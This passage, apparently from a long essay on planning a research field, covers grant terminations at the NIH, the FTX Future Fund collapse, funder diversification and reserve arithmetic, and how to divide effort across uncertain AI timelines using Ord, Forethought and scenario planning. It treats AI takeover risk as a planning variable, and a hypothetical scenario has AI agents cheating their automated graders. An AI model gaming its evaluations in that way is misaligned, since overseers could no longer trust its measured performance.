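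The courts have helped some researchers much more than others. In June 2025 a federal judge in Massachusetts held that the NIH's grant terminations were "void and illegal" (Waldman, *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*, 2025). On 21 August the Supreme Court voted five to four to let the NIH go ahead with more than a thousand of them (Manatt, *Supreme Court Allows NIH Grant Terminations, Creating a Potential Hurdle*, 2025). The administration put the sum at stake at $783 million. The Supreme Court left in place the ruling against the NIH's internal guidance but thought the judge probably had no power to order the payments, so the researchers did not get their money back (Crowell & Moring, *Supreme Court Stays District Court Order Vacating NIH Grant Terminations*).

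Researchers at the University of California did better with a different argument, that the agencies had violated their right to free speech by punishing them for their viewpoints. Agencies had terminated more than $900 million of the university's grants between January and July 2025. Lower courts ordered them to restore almost all of it, CalMatters reports, and on 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the administration's appeal. But Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026) notes that grantees without a free-speech claim still have to go to a separate court for contract disputes, and that an appeals court in another part of the country has lifted an injunction against the same presidential orders.

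The administration asked Congress to cut the NIH's 2026 budget by 41 per cent, or about $19.6 billion, but Congress kept it roughly level. But NPR's *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026) found that the NIH committed its funds about 44 days later than usual in the 2025 fiscal year and 42 days later in 2026, up to early July. The agency renewed 3.9 per cent of existing grants at least 90 days late in 2025 and 2.7 per cent in 2026, compared with 0.7 per cent in the four years before.

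Universities that lend researchers money to cover a funding gap usually do so for no more than 90 days. When Ryan Gutenkunst, who heads a department at the University of Arizona, did not receive his grant renewal on time, he started planning whom he might have to dismiss. His university covered the gap, and the grant came through after two and a half months. He told NPR that delays of more than 90 days had in some cases led to lost research and jobs, and had made universities more reluctant to lend.

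Total funding stayed level, but the same policy shock also sharply changed how it was divided among subjects. Funding for research on the health of racial and ethnic minorities fell by 29 per cent from 2024 to 2025, a drop of more than $1 billion, while funding for machine learning and AI rose by $468 million.

None of this was settled by late 2026. In a lawsuit filed in September, Protect Democracy claims that terminations have restarted and that the NIH now screens grants for 235 terms. Lawmakers have delayed new White House rules on grants until mid-December at the earliest, according to Education Week's *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule* (2026). The Senate's appropriations committee did not release its 2027 bill for health research until 16 November, six weeks into the fiscal year, according to KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department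 of State, Foreign Operations* (2026). By then, a researcher who lost a grant in March 2025 might have spent 20 months in court or out of work.

### An institute with a new remit

The US AI Safety Institute survived the same change of government under a different name. The Biden administration had set it up in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, to test advanced AI systems and write guidance on their risks. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind much of Biden's AI policy, and the institute's director left in February. On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

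The new centre had to promote American industry and oppose foreign regulation that the government considered burdensome. It also had to assess foreign AI systems, and that September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But it still tested models for risks to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and remained the companies' main contact in government for voluntary tests. Both administrations wanted somebody who could measure what a model can do, which is probably why the institute survived. Staff who had built such tests could continue much of their work, but there was less work for anyone hired to study wider social harms.

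The centre has survived but is still not secure. The AI policy writer Leicht describes it as "embattled" in *The Flood*. In 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft law that would strengthen and fund it.

### Two surges and what followed

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled the NIH budget from about $13.6 billion to about $27 billion, with support from both parties. The budget grew by almost 15 per cent a year. Universities built laboratories and hired researchers, many of whom depended on future grants for their salaries. After 2003 the budget rose more slowly than the cost of research.

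In 2003 the NIH funded about 10,400 of the 34,700 research project proposals it received, or 30 per cent. In 2006 it funded about 9,100 of 45,700, or 20 per cent. If the number of proposals had stayed the same, the success rate would have fallen only to about 26 per cent. The extra proposals caused more than half of the drop, and many presumably came from people and laboratories that the boom had brought in. Students who began a five-year doctorate in 2000 graduated in 2005, after the growth had ended.

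The FTX Future Fund collapsed after about nine months. It opened in February 2022 with money from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, much of it for work on AI risk and pandemics. By September it had committed about $160 million. On 10 November its staff resigned, saying they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promises. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some grantees had already hired people, and one team preparing for emergencies lost the grant it had counted on.

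FTX grantees could lose even money they had already received, because the people managing a bankrupt company can try to recover earlier payments for its creditors. Effective Ventures, a charity that had received FTX money, agreed to pay back about $27 million. A grantee that had saved part of its FTX grant as a reserve might have had to return that too.

Grantees turned to Open Philanthropy, the field's other large funder. It invited some of them to apply but paused most new commitments in the same areas while it reconsidered its plans. It had more requests than before, and its main donors, whose wealth was largely in technology shares, had become poorer during the year.

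### One funder or three?

Suppose the invented field can get its $10 million a year from one funder or from three that each give a third. Each funder has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in any year. The expected loss is $1 million in both cases, since 10 per cent of $10 million is the same as three times 10 per cent of $3.33 million.

If three funders each have a 10 per cent chance of leaving in a given year and decide independently, the chance that all of them leave that year is 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent. The chance that at least one leaves is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 per cent. The field is much less likely to lose all its funding at once than if it had one such funder, but it will have to deal with a departure nearly three times as often.

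However, funders are rarely independent. They may hold similar investments, follow the same political news or treat each other's decisions as advice. Suppose each funder still has a 10 per cent chance of leaving each year, but this includes a 5 per cent chance of an event that drives away all three at once, such as a crash in technology shares. The yearly chance of losing all three is then 5 per cent.

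| Loss in one year | One funder | Three independent funders | Three funders with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 72.9% | 80.8% |
| One third | – | 24.3% | 13.5% |
| Two thirds | – | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Everything | 10% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Expected loss | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Going from one funder to three halves the risk of losing everything in this example, but it would divide that risk by a hundred if the funders were independent. Even a 1 per cent chance of an event that hits all three would raise the risk from 0.1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. So a planner who already has two funders from the technology industry may gain more from a small government grant than from a third technology donor.

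Since the expected loss is always the same, three funders are better than one only if losing everything is more than three times as bad as losing a third. For most fields it surely is. With two thirds of its money, the invented field could keep about 27 of its 40 researchers and look for a replacement funder, but with no money it would break up. However, if a centre's fixed costs are so high that it cannot run on two thirds of its budget, it faces a 27.1 per cent chance of closing each year with three independent funders, against 10 per cent with one. Such a centre should add funders only if it also saves enough to cover a missing third.

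Each funder's share of the budget also matters. A field that gets 80 per cent of its money from one funder and 10 per cent from each of two others still has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing at least 80 per cent of its budget.

Extra funders also take up researchers' time. If applications and reports for each one take half a researcher's year, adding two would cost the invented field $250,000, or 2.5 per cent of its budget. That is a small cost for the protection they add, even if a shared cause could lead several funders to cut support at once. The cost can be far higher when funders set conflicting conditions. American stem cell researchers who combined federal money with private money for unapproved cell lines had to keep two physically separate laboratories. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* describes the burden of new staff, equipment and supplies, and quotes Fred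 Gage of the Salk Institute, who said he was limiting his effort in the field.

### Reserves, other countries and political support

A reserve is the simplest protection against a late payment. For the invented field, 90 days of spending comes to about $2.5 million. It could build that reserve in five years by saving 5 per cent of its budget each year, which would mean employing two fewer researchers in the meantime. This would have covered most of the late NIH renewals but not the cancelled grants, for which researchers might have needed a year's spending or more. At the same rate, a full year's reserve would take 20 years to build, so few fields will ever have one. It makes more sense to decide in advance whom a small reserve would protect. $2.5 million would pay for ten researchers for a year, and doctoral students partway through a thesis have a good claim to come first.

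Reserves are also more reliable when research groups hold the money themselves. A funder may not pay what it promised, as the Future Fund's grantees discovered, and a university may be unable to lend, even if it is willing, when every department needs a loan in the same month.

Working in several countries protects a field against a policy change in one of them, if the foreign laboratories can do the work. In 2001 only a handful of groups outside the United States could isolate and maintain human embryonic stem cells, so Americans had few potential partners. Most countries with permissive rules also had much less money for the research. The invented field could keep two of its researchers in a second country for $500,000 a year, though this would cause some inconvenience. If the first country banned the research, those two could not replace the other 38, but they would have equipment, permits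 and local knowledge that newcomers would lack.

When policy changes abruptly, a field and a country can have different interests. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people saw American restrictions as a chance to become important in regenerative medicine. American scientists lost some of their lead as a result, but the research continued.

Bipartisan support seems to protect institutions and total budgets better than it protects particular subjects. A Congress controlled by the president's own party rejected his cut to the NIH but did not prevent him from defunding work on minority health. A field can try to describe its work in terms that both parties accept. Replacing the word "diversity" in a study of leaves does no harm, but more is lost when the disputed word accurately describes the research. A cancer research centre at the University of Southern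 California, for example, has dropped "equity" from its name, although it studied health equity. If such changes stop people outside the field from finding or understanding its work, they do some of the damage that the researchers wanted to avoid.

Breadth also takes a long time to build and may mean giving up some demands. If the AI Safety Institute had insisted on its full original remit in 2025, it might well have closed. Whether an institute is worth saving after such a compromise depends on what it still does, and this one kept the tests, though critics can reply that an institute that accepts any remit is not worth saving.

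### How quickly should a field spend a windfall?

AI safety may also be about to receive a surge of money. Leicht expects many employees of the leading AI companies to spend heavily on American AI policy once those companies go public and make them very rich. He thinks the field is unprepared, because only a few organisations in Washington have the staff and reputation to use so much money, and most of them follow the same strategy. He expects donations to those few to provoke opposition that costs much less to organise than the original campaign. His example is the 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where two groups spent heavily for and against Alex Bores, a candidate known for his work on AI safety. Bores lost despite $19 million spent in his support.

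Leicht proposes a larger number of separate organisations whose success does not depend on the same events. They would need time to recruit experienced people, test their messages and earn trust, so he wants existing foundations to start them before the new money arrives, and future donors to say now what they would support.

People who prefer concentration argue that only one large coalition, including labour unions and child-safety groups, can win a majority for regulation. Leicht takes this seriously but doubts that extra money achieves much when both sides of a contest are already funding it. A single primary election is weak evidence for that doubt. He also admits to liking the Trahan–Obernolte draft, which the largest safety groups opposed, so in arguing for variety he is partly arguing for groups that would agree with him. Research grants seldom provoke opponents to spend money, so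 his doubt applies less to a research field, but the shortage of people and organisations ready to use the money does carry over.

Still, a field has good reasons to spend quickly. If a breakthrough or a major law is two years away, money saved for year five will come too late to influence it. Donors can lose interest or run out of money, and public money can expire. According to Education Week, the US government's institute for education research received some of its 2025 funds more than a year late and had only a few months left to spend them.

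A sudden increase in funding causes trouble mostly when a field quickly commits the money to long-term spending. Suppose the invented field spends all of its $10 million a year on five-year grants, a fifth of which end each year, and a new donor then adds another $10 million a year. If the field commits everything at once, it can begin grants worth $12 million a year in year 1, using the new $10 million and the $2 million freed by grants that have ended. In each of the next four years, it can begin grants worth only $2 million a year, because the rest is already committed. At $250,000 a year per researcher, it has 48 openings in the first year and 8 in the second. If it instead begins grants worth $4 million a year each year, it has 16 openings every year and some money left over at first.

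| Year | New grants if it commits everything at once | New grants if it grows steadily | Left for one-off spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 million | $4 million | $8 million |
| 2 | $2 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| 3 | $2 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| 4 | $2 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| 5 | $2 million | $4 million | $0 |
| 6 | $12 million | $4 million | $0 |

The field can spend the remaining $20 million as fast as it likes on things that don't commit it to further funding, such as a dataset, a piece of equipment, a series of workshops or one-year fellowships for people from other disciplines. Some of these will be worth less than another long grant would have been, and someone must have time to organise them.

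Steady growth also limits the damage if the donor leaves. Suppose the extra money stops after year 3, leaving the field with an income of $10 million a year. A field that had committed everything at once would owe $18 million in year 4. A field that had grown steadily would owe $14 million in year 4, $12 million in year 5, and less than its income after that. Its total shortfall would be $6 million, which it could cover by saving a third of the $18 million left over in the first three years.

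## How should effort be divided when nobody knows how soon a breakthrough will come?

The invented field does not know when its breakthrough will come, so it has to divide its money between work that will help soon and work that will help only later. If it knew the breakthrough was two years away, it would stop admitting doctoral students and start writing advice for governments, whereas if it knew it had twenty years, it would train people first. People who work on the risks of AI have argued about this division at length, usually in terms of timelines, which are beliefs about when a given breakthrough will arrive. They disagree partly about dates and partly about how much good a piece of work could do if a particular date turned out to be right.

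### When an hour of work does most good

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), gives one reason to put off work on a distant danger and four reasons to begin early. The reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a problem is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safe may find that another danger mattered more, that regulation would have achieved more than research, or that the AI industry would have solved the problem anyway. Someone who started later would have had a better idea of what to work on.

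The first reason to start early is course setting, because a field heading in the wrong direction wastes less effort if somebody notices in year 1 than in year 6. The second is self-improvement. People who learn a skill sooner can use it for longer, and the same is true of an organisation that learns to run itself well. The third is growth. Ord thinks that one early hour spent on recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later. The last is serial depth. Some research has to happen in a fixed order, like building the storeys of a skyscraper, so ten times as many people cannot do it in a tenth of the time. Ord is least sure about this reason, because the examples he knows from business suggest that a couple of years' head start is enough.

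Ord concludes that people should start by choosing a direction and building up resources with many uses, such as money, influence and supporters, and leave most of the specific research until the danger is closer. He thinks it plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that early work on growth or direction has ten times the value. Both figures are guesses, made when a survey of experts put the chance of human-level AI at 50% by 2040, or by 2050 among the leading researchers, so Ord was planning for a wait of 25 to 35 years.

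Ord allows some early research to find out whether the danger is real and to make the subject respectable. Readers of the Global Priorities Project's version wanted more of this research. One pointed out that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talk about research attracts people who like to talk, and that people learn things by working on a problem that they can't learn by planning. Drexler took molecular nanotechnology to the public first and then had trouble with the chemists, which supports this reader's view.

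### Broad timelines

By 2026 many forecasts put advanced AI much sooner than before, and Ord returned to the question in *Broad Timelines*, from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the arrival of very advanced AI. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad enough and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, and he gives an 80 per cent chance that it will arrive in 3 to 100 years.

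Ord argues that everyone should have a distribution roughly this broad, because well-informed people from several disciplines still disagree, and anyone with a narrow range has to assume that nearly all the others are wrong. The forecasters are also less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI early, thinks 2028 is the most likely single year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental work. But his median is 2030, and he gives a 10 per cent chance that it takes until after 2050. These wide ranges are weaker evidence than they look, since a forecaster can model the early scenarios in detail and then add a long tail for everything else.

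Ord gives the example of writing a book, which he reckons takes about five years from the first plan to a real effect on the world. He sees about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within that time, so on average a new book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. He would be annoyed if AI arrived just before publication, but he judges the project by its average result. The book is therefore worth writing if it would otherwise be at least 1.25 times as good as something he could finish at once, and people's best option is often several times better than their second best. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first.

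From this Ord infers that people who work on AI risk probably underrate long projects. His list of such projects begins with founding a research field. Ten years ago he had to ask a colleague what "AI governance" meant, and hundreds of people now work in it. His claim that people underrate long projects is the least secure part of the essay, because he admits that he doesn't know everything the field is working on, and his examples are all successes, two of them his own (a book and a charity he co-founded). He is more confident that governments and the wider world prepare too little for an early breakthrough.

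Long projects also have to work in a world that has changed. If transformative AI comes in 2035, the United States will probably have had two more presidential elections, and different companies may lead the industry, using different methods. Researchers who plan around the people now in charge are therefore betting, perhaps unintentionally, on an early date.

### What a late result has to be worth

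Ord's book calculation extends to any project. Suppose that a breakthrough has the same chance, *h*, of happening each year, and that it would make all unfinished work worthless. The chance of seven years passing without a breakthrough is (1 − *h*)⁷. A project finished in year 8 is exposed to this risk for seven more years than one finished in year 1, so to be equally good it must be worth (1 − *h*)⁻⁷ times as much if finished. That is 1.43 times as much when *h* is 5 per cent, 2.09 times at 10 per cent and 4.77 times at 20 per cent.

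Ord's forecast of 1 in 5 over five years implies a yearly chance of about 4.4 per cent and a required multiple of about 1.4. Kokotajlo's even odds over four years imply about 16 per cent a year and a multiple of about 3.4. The two men are forecasting slightly different things, but the comparison is still useful. A planner who fully accepts Kokotajlo's dates should still choose the project for year 8 if it would do four times as much good.

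No forecaster really believes that the yearly chance of AI transforming the world is constant. Kokotajlo puts 28 per cent on it happening in the current US presidential term, 35 per cent on the next, 13 per cent on the one after and 24 per cent on everything later. If it hasn't happened by the end of the current term, his figures imply a chance of about 15 per cent a year for the next four years and about 10 per cent a year for the four after that. So even on his view, long projects would become a better bet in the mid-2030s if it still hadn't happened.

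Uncertainty about *h* also favours long projects a little. Suppose a planner thinks that 5 per cent and 20 per cent a year are equally likely. The chance of surviving seven years is 70 per cent at the lower rate and 21 per cent at the higher, which averages about 45 per cent and gives a multiple of 2.2. Using the average rate of 12.5 per cent would give 2.55, which is too high because it undercounts the cases where the breakthrough is slow to come, and long projects do most of their good in those cases.

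Unfinished research can still be valuable after a breakthrough. Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that AI systems could complete half-finished research. People would still have to tell those systems which lines of research to pursue, and they could do that better if somebody had already worked out the questions. Charbel-Raphaël replies that a breakthrough within months or a few years would still make such research about 10 times less useful, and that theory that started in the wrong direction could mislead the AI systems that inherit it.

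Both positions fit into the calculation. If a project keeps a share *s* of its value when the breakthrough comes first, and *S* is the chance that no breakthrough comes during the seven years, the required multiple becomes 1/(*S* + *s*(1 − *S*)). With a 20 per cent chance of a breakthrough each year, the multiple falls from 4.77 to 3.46 if a tenth of the value survives, and to 1.65 if half does. It never exceeds 1/*s*, so a planner who is sure that half the value would survive should accept any late project worth at least twice as much as the early one, however soon the breakthrough may come.

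### The case for favouring an early breakthrough

The calculation so far treats an hour of work as equally useful whenever the breakthrough comes. Many people who want to concentrate on early arrival think this is wrong, and they have a good argument. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work early and on risks that might come early, because nobody knows when the risks will arrive, extra work brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on them later.

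Suppose the invented field has 40 researchers now and that number grows by 25 per cent a year. They will have done 90 researcher-years of work if the breakthrough comes at the end of year 2, and about 794 if it comes at the end of year 8. Suppose also that each doubling of the total does the same amount of good, which is a common way to model diminishing returns. One extra researcher-year is then worth nearly nine times as much if the breakthrough comes at the earlier date. A planner could think the later date eight times as likely and still do slightly better to prepare for the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt reaches a similar conclusion about AI in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, arguing that we may be underinvesting in scenarios where AI comes soon, even though they are relatively unlikely, because there will be no time to deal with them later.

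Another reader of Ord's 2014 essay objected that whoever solves the easy problems first leaves only hard ones for others, so starting early gains nothing overall. This is right if the later researchers have time to do their work before the breakthrough, but if it comes in year 2, most of them never start. Neglected work therefore has extra value only if the breakthrough comes early, and a planner who counts that extra value in every scenario will overestimate the value of early work.

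An early breakthrough may also be more dangerous, since governments and researchers will have had less time to prepare. But work on the more dangerous case doesn't always do more good. Suppose some effort doubles the odds of a good outcome. A 50 per cent chance would rise to 67 per cent, but a 95 per cent chance would rise only to about 97, and a 1 per cent chance to about 2. Effort therefore helps most when good and bad outcomes are about equally likely. People who are fairly optimistic overall should concentrate on an early breakthrough, because that is where the outcome is less certain. Those who think an early breakthrough would almost certainly end in disaster should concentrate on a late one, for the same reason.

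The last argument is that preparation for an early breakthrough has to happen now, while preparation for a late one can wait. This is persuasive for a policy brief or a safety test, but it fails for anything with a long lead time, because a student who starts a five-year doctorate in year 7 won't graduate by year 8.

A simple way to include these arguments is to multiply the value of early work by a bonus. The table gives the required multiple for a project in year 8. Its last column assumes that early work is worth double because so few people are doing it.

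| Yearly chance of a breakthrough | Nothing survives | A tenth survives | Half survives | Half survives, early work counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.43 | 1.37 | 1.18 | 2.36 |
| 10% | 2.09 | 1.89 | 1.35 | 2.71 |
| 20% | 4.77 | 3.46 | 1.65 | 3.31 |

At 5 per cent a year, the bonus matters far more than the breakthrough itself.

### Growing first or working now

Recruitment and fundraising are the long projects most likely to return many times the effort put into them, because their results compound. If effort spent on growth gains value at a rate *g* each year, it is worth (1 + *g*)⁷ times as much after seven years. With an annual breakthrough risk of *h*, its expected value is ((1 + *g*)(1 − *h*))⁷ times the original. Growing first is better than working now if *h* is below *g*/(1 + *g*).

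The best available figure for *g* is the past growth rate of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time and includes many people who work on AI risk. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts this rate at 10 to 25 per cent a year. The break-even chance of a breakthrough is 9.1 per cent a year at 10 per cent growth and 20 per cent a year at 25 per cent growth. If the actual chance is 10 per cent a year, the expected value of effort spent on growth would fall by about 7 per cent over seven years at the slower growth rate and more than double at the faster one.

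These break-even points probably favour growth too much. The movement's past growth includes people who would have joined anyway, so an extra dollar spent on recruiting may produce less growth than the average suggests. Growth also slows once the most interested people have joined, as Ord noted in 2014, and he warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. At 25 per cent growth a year, the invented field would have 191 researchers by year 8 and need about $48 million a year to pay them, but it has only $10 million.

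### Forethought's estimates

The same note from Forethought makes the most careful attempt to separate how useful a strategy would be in a given scenario from how likely that scenario is. It defines leverage as a strategy's expected impact if the scenario comes true. It compares three scenarios, in which AI systems become able to do all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

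Forethought treats the leverage of people who want to prevent an AI takeover as depending on how much they can reduce the risk and how good the future would be without a takeover. Arguments for focusing on short timelines usually consider only the reduction in risk, but halving the risk of an AI takeover achieves less if a small group of people is likely to seize power instead. For people who want to improve the future in other ways, leverage depends on how much better they can make it and how likely humanity is to avoid an AI takeover.

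Two people at Forethought estimated how good the future would be if a breakthrough came in 2027, 2035 or 2045 and no takeover happened. Each multiplied the probabilities that no tiny group ends up with nearly all power, that no other catastrophe occurs, that enough people with good values have influence, and that society goes on to reflect and bargain well. One got 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. The other got 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. These estimates are far apart, but comparing scenarios requires only the ratios within each set. The future after a 2035 breakthrough is 29 per cent better than after a 2027 one on the first set of estimates, and 54 per cent better on the second. So cutting the risk of a takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

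The choice also depends on how likely each scenario is. A planner who thinks 2035 is three times as likely as 2027 would need to achieve between 3.9 and 4.6 times as much risk reduction in the 2027 scenario to prefer it.

Forethought suggests that people plan for different timelines depending on what they can offer. Researchers and policymakers who already know the subject and can start at once should probably focus on early scenarios, in which skilled people will be scarcer than money. Funders should focus more on 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two, and a later, slower transition might let them pay for large amounts of AI labour. People who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover should tentatively plan for 2045, when humanity is more likely to have avoided one. However, they may have less influence by then, because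 governments or Chinese companies may run the leading projects.

The numbers deserve little trust. Forethought calls several of them "illegible guesses" and says that the same two people might have ranked 2027 highest if they had made the estimates on a different day. The result depends heavily on the political judgement that China would have more influence after a later breakthrough and that this would make the future worse. The growth rates and the advice to funders also rest on untested assumptions. The method is still useful despite these doubts, and anyone who claims that early scenarios offer more leverage should say what happens after the immediate danger has passed.

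### The three stages again

In the invented field's roadmap, the agenda is due at the end of year 3, the first doctoral graduates at the end of year 8 and the first major piece of advice at the end of year 10. The next table shows how valuable each must be, as a multiple of the value of work that produces results at the end of year 1. The share of each output's value that survives a breakthrough is also invented. I assumed that half-trained people can move to a new problem, as many language researchers did after ChatGPT, that some of the agenda's questions will last, and that advice on how to prepare for a breakthrough is nearly useless once it has happened.

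| Result | Share that survives | 5% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, year 3 | 30% | 1.07 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Graduates, year 8 | 60% | 1.14 | 1.26 | 1.46 |
| Advice, year 10 | 10% | 1.50 | 2.23 | 4.53 |

The graduates arrive only two years before the advice, but they need a much smaller multiple because much of their value would survive an early breakthrough. The roadmap schedules the work most vulnerable to such a breakthrough last.

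Bringing the field's advice forward from year 10 to year 2 makes sense at a 10 per cent yearly chance of a breakthrough unless the later advice would be about twice as good. It might easily be, because in year 2 the researchers haven't agreed on their questions, and officials who receive bad advice may not ask again. If Ord's guess about nearsightedness applied here, and early advice had a tenth of the value of later advice, the field should wait even at 20 per cent a year, when later advice has to be about four times as good. But he was thinking of a wait of several decades, and a field can surely see eight years ahead better than thirty. In year 2 it could also advise on matters that depend less on details, such as how to report accidents or whom to call in an emergency.

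### Disagreements about dates and about leverage

Two people arguing about whether to fund a doctoral programme may wrongly think they disagree about timelines. Suppose both expect a 10 per cent chance of a breakthrough each year. One thinks half of a student's work would survive it and gives no bonus to early work, so she needs the programme to be worth 1.35 times as much as the alternative. Her colleague thinks nothing would survive and counts early work double, so he needs it to be worth 4.18 times as much. They are further apart than Ord and Kokotajlo, whose dates imply multiples of 1.4 and 3.4 when the other assumptions are the same for both.

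People who disagree about how to divide effort could ask each other what they would do if they agreed on when a breakthrough will come. If their answers don't change, another year of forecasting will not settle the argument. They need other evidence about how much difference the work would make, such as what became of unfinished work in fields that a breakthrough has already overtaken. The archive of protein structures became more valuable after AlphaFold 2, while many half-written dissertations on language processing lost their purpose.

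A field should divide its money between early and late work because both have diminishing returns. A required multiple shows only which of two projects is better, so used alone it would send all the money to one of them. Suppose that each doubling of the money for early work does a fixed amount of good, and that each doubling for late work does three times as much, but only if no breakthrough comes for seven more years. If *h* is the yearly chance of a breakthrough, the best split is then in proportion to 1 for early work and 3(1 − *h*)⁷ for late work. Of the invented field's $10 million a year, early work should get $3.2 million if the yearly chance is 5 per cent, $4.1 million if it is 10 per cent and $6.1 million if it is 20 per cent. The threefold advantage is made up, and a different figure would change all three amounts. But raising the yearly chance fourfold, from 5 to 20 per cent,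 less than doubles the early budget, and both kinds of work always get some money.

Individual researchers needn't divide their time the way the field does. A former official who can get a meeting with a minister next month is more useful on short-term work than on a ten-year plan, while a first-year student, who has little to tell the minister, is better suited to the long-term work. Each can specialise as long as somebody tracks the field's total effort, which requires a list of who is preparing for what.

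## How can a plan be tested against several futures?

The calculations about early and late work all needed a yearly chance of a breakthrough, which experts disagree about widely. A planner can also describe several futures first, work out how the plan would do in each, and consider probabilities afterwards. Disagreement about when a breakthrough will come matters less if the plan does tolerably well in all of them. If the plan fails badly in one, the planner knows that the probability of that future is worth debating.

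### Scenario planning

The oil company Shell made this approach famous. Pierre Wack, who led its scenario work in the early 1970s, described it in two 1985 Harvard Business Review articles. His first scenarios only combined the obvious uncertainties and gave managers nothing to act on. His team then separated what was already bound to happen from what was still uncertain, and concluded that the oil-exporting countries would soon be able to raise prices and have reason to. When prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, Shell's managers had already thought about such a world. Wack reports that they adjusted sooner than their competitors, but he was describing his own work, and this is only one case.

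In 2024 Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, proposed using scenarios to plan for AI risks. His main reason is that forecasts in this area are poor. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, forecasters on the website Metaculus did only slightly better than chance, although another analysis of different questions was more favourable. The Forecasting Research Institute later had AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records debate the chance that AI would cause human extinction, and after months the two groups still disagreed.

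In this proposal, a scenario is a combination of values for a few "strategic parameters", the features of the world that would change what a planner should do. The invented field might start with the decision whether to keep its staged roadmap. It would list the uncertain facts that could change that decision, such as when the breakthrough comes and whether governments still want outside advice. It would then combine the values of these facts, discard the impossible combinations and write a short story about each of the others. Finally, it would check the roadmap against each story year by year and note where the roadmap fails.

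Two parameters with two values each produce four futures, and with three values each they produce nine. Examining the parameters one at a time would be quicker but could mislead. Convergence Analysis gives the example of someone who would prefer advanced AI to arrive in 20 years rather than 5, and would also prefer it to be easy to make safe. If it is easy to make safe, the same person may want it sooner. Similarly, an early breakthrough might greatly help the invented field if officials were asking for advice, but ruin it if they weren't.

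The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable as parameters are added. Convergence Analysis puts the limit for reasoning by hand at about four to six parameters. Hua and Belfield's study of EU competition law had six, which made 486 combinations, so they looked at most of the parameters separately and missed how they interact. Kilian and colleagues used 14 parameters, which made more than 15 million combinations, so they asked experts for forecasts and used software to find four typical clusters. As Convergence Analysis points out, those four scenarios are only as accurate as the experts' forecasts, and doubts about expert forecasts were the reason for using scenarios.

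A planner also has to decide what would count as success. Convergence Analysis distinguishes threat models, which describe how a catastrophe could happen, from theories of victory, which describe how people could avoid one. It expects theories of victory to be more useful for judging strategies, because it is easier to design a plan to reach one outcome than to avoid many. The invented field could define success as giving advice that influences the first major law on its technology. A goal like "being influential" would be too vague, since almost any plan could meet it.

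Few plans work in every future, so the exercise usually produces a list of futures in which the plan works and a list of those in which it doesn't. Forecasting is still needed, but forecasters can concentrate on which group of futures is more likely.

### Five scenarios for AI

One finished set of scenarios is *The future of AI*, which the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote for policymakers who want to test their policies. The team worked from August 2024 to April 2025. According to the centre's account of the method, they began with 25 parameters and kept nine that were important to decisions and as independent of each other as possible. They left out job losses, for example, because these depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become, which another parameter already covered.

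The team turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, which gave 512 possible sets of answers. It then ruled out pairs and triplets of answers that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It gives four examples of these exclusions, which would leave 210 of the 512 sets if applied strictly. The team sorted the remaining sets into groups and arrived at five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete.

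In the scenario called Plateau, developers run out of good training data, AI agents learn to cheat their automated graders, and progress levels off in 2026. One company then stakes everything on a final, enormous training run. In one ending, the run disappoints, investors pull out and AI becomes a cheap, ordinary tool. In the other, it succeeds in mid-2027, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and hackers use it on a huge scale. By mid-2028, the United States, the EU and China have rushed to pass matching laws against publishing such models.

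Suppose the invented field studies AI and started in 2026. In the first ending, it would have plenty of time, but its funders might lose interest in a technology that had stopped advancing. In the second, governments would write the main rules in year 3, while the field was still settling its questions. The roadmap fails completely in the second ending, even though the scenario starts with a slowdown. A planner who considered only "fast" and "slow" progress might have missed that failure.

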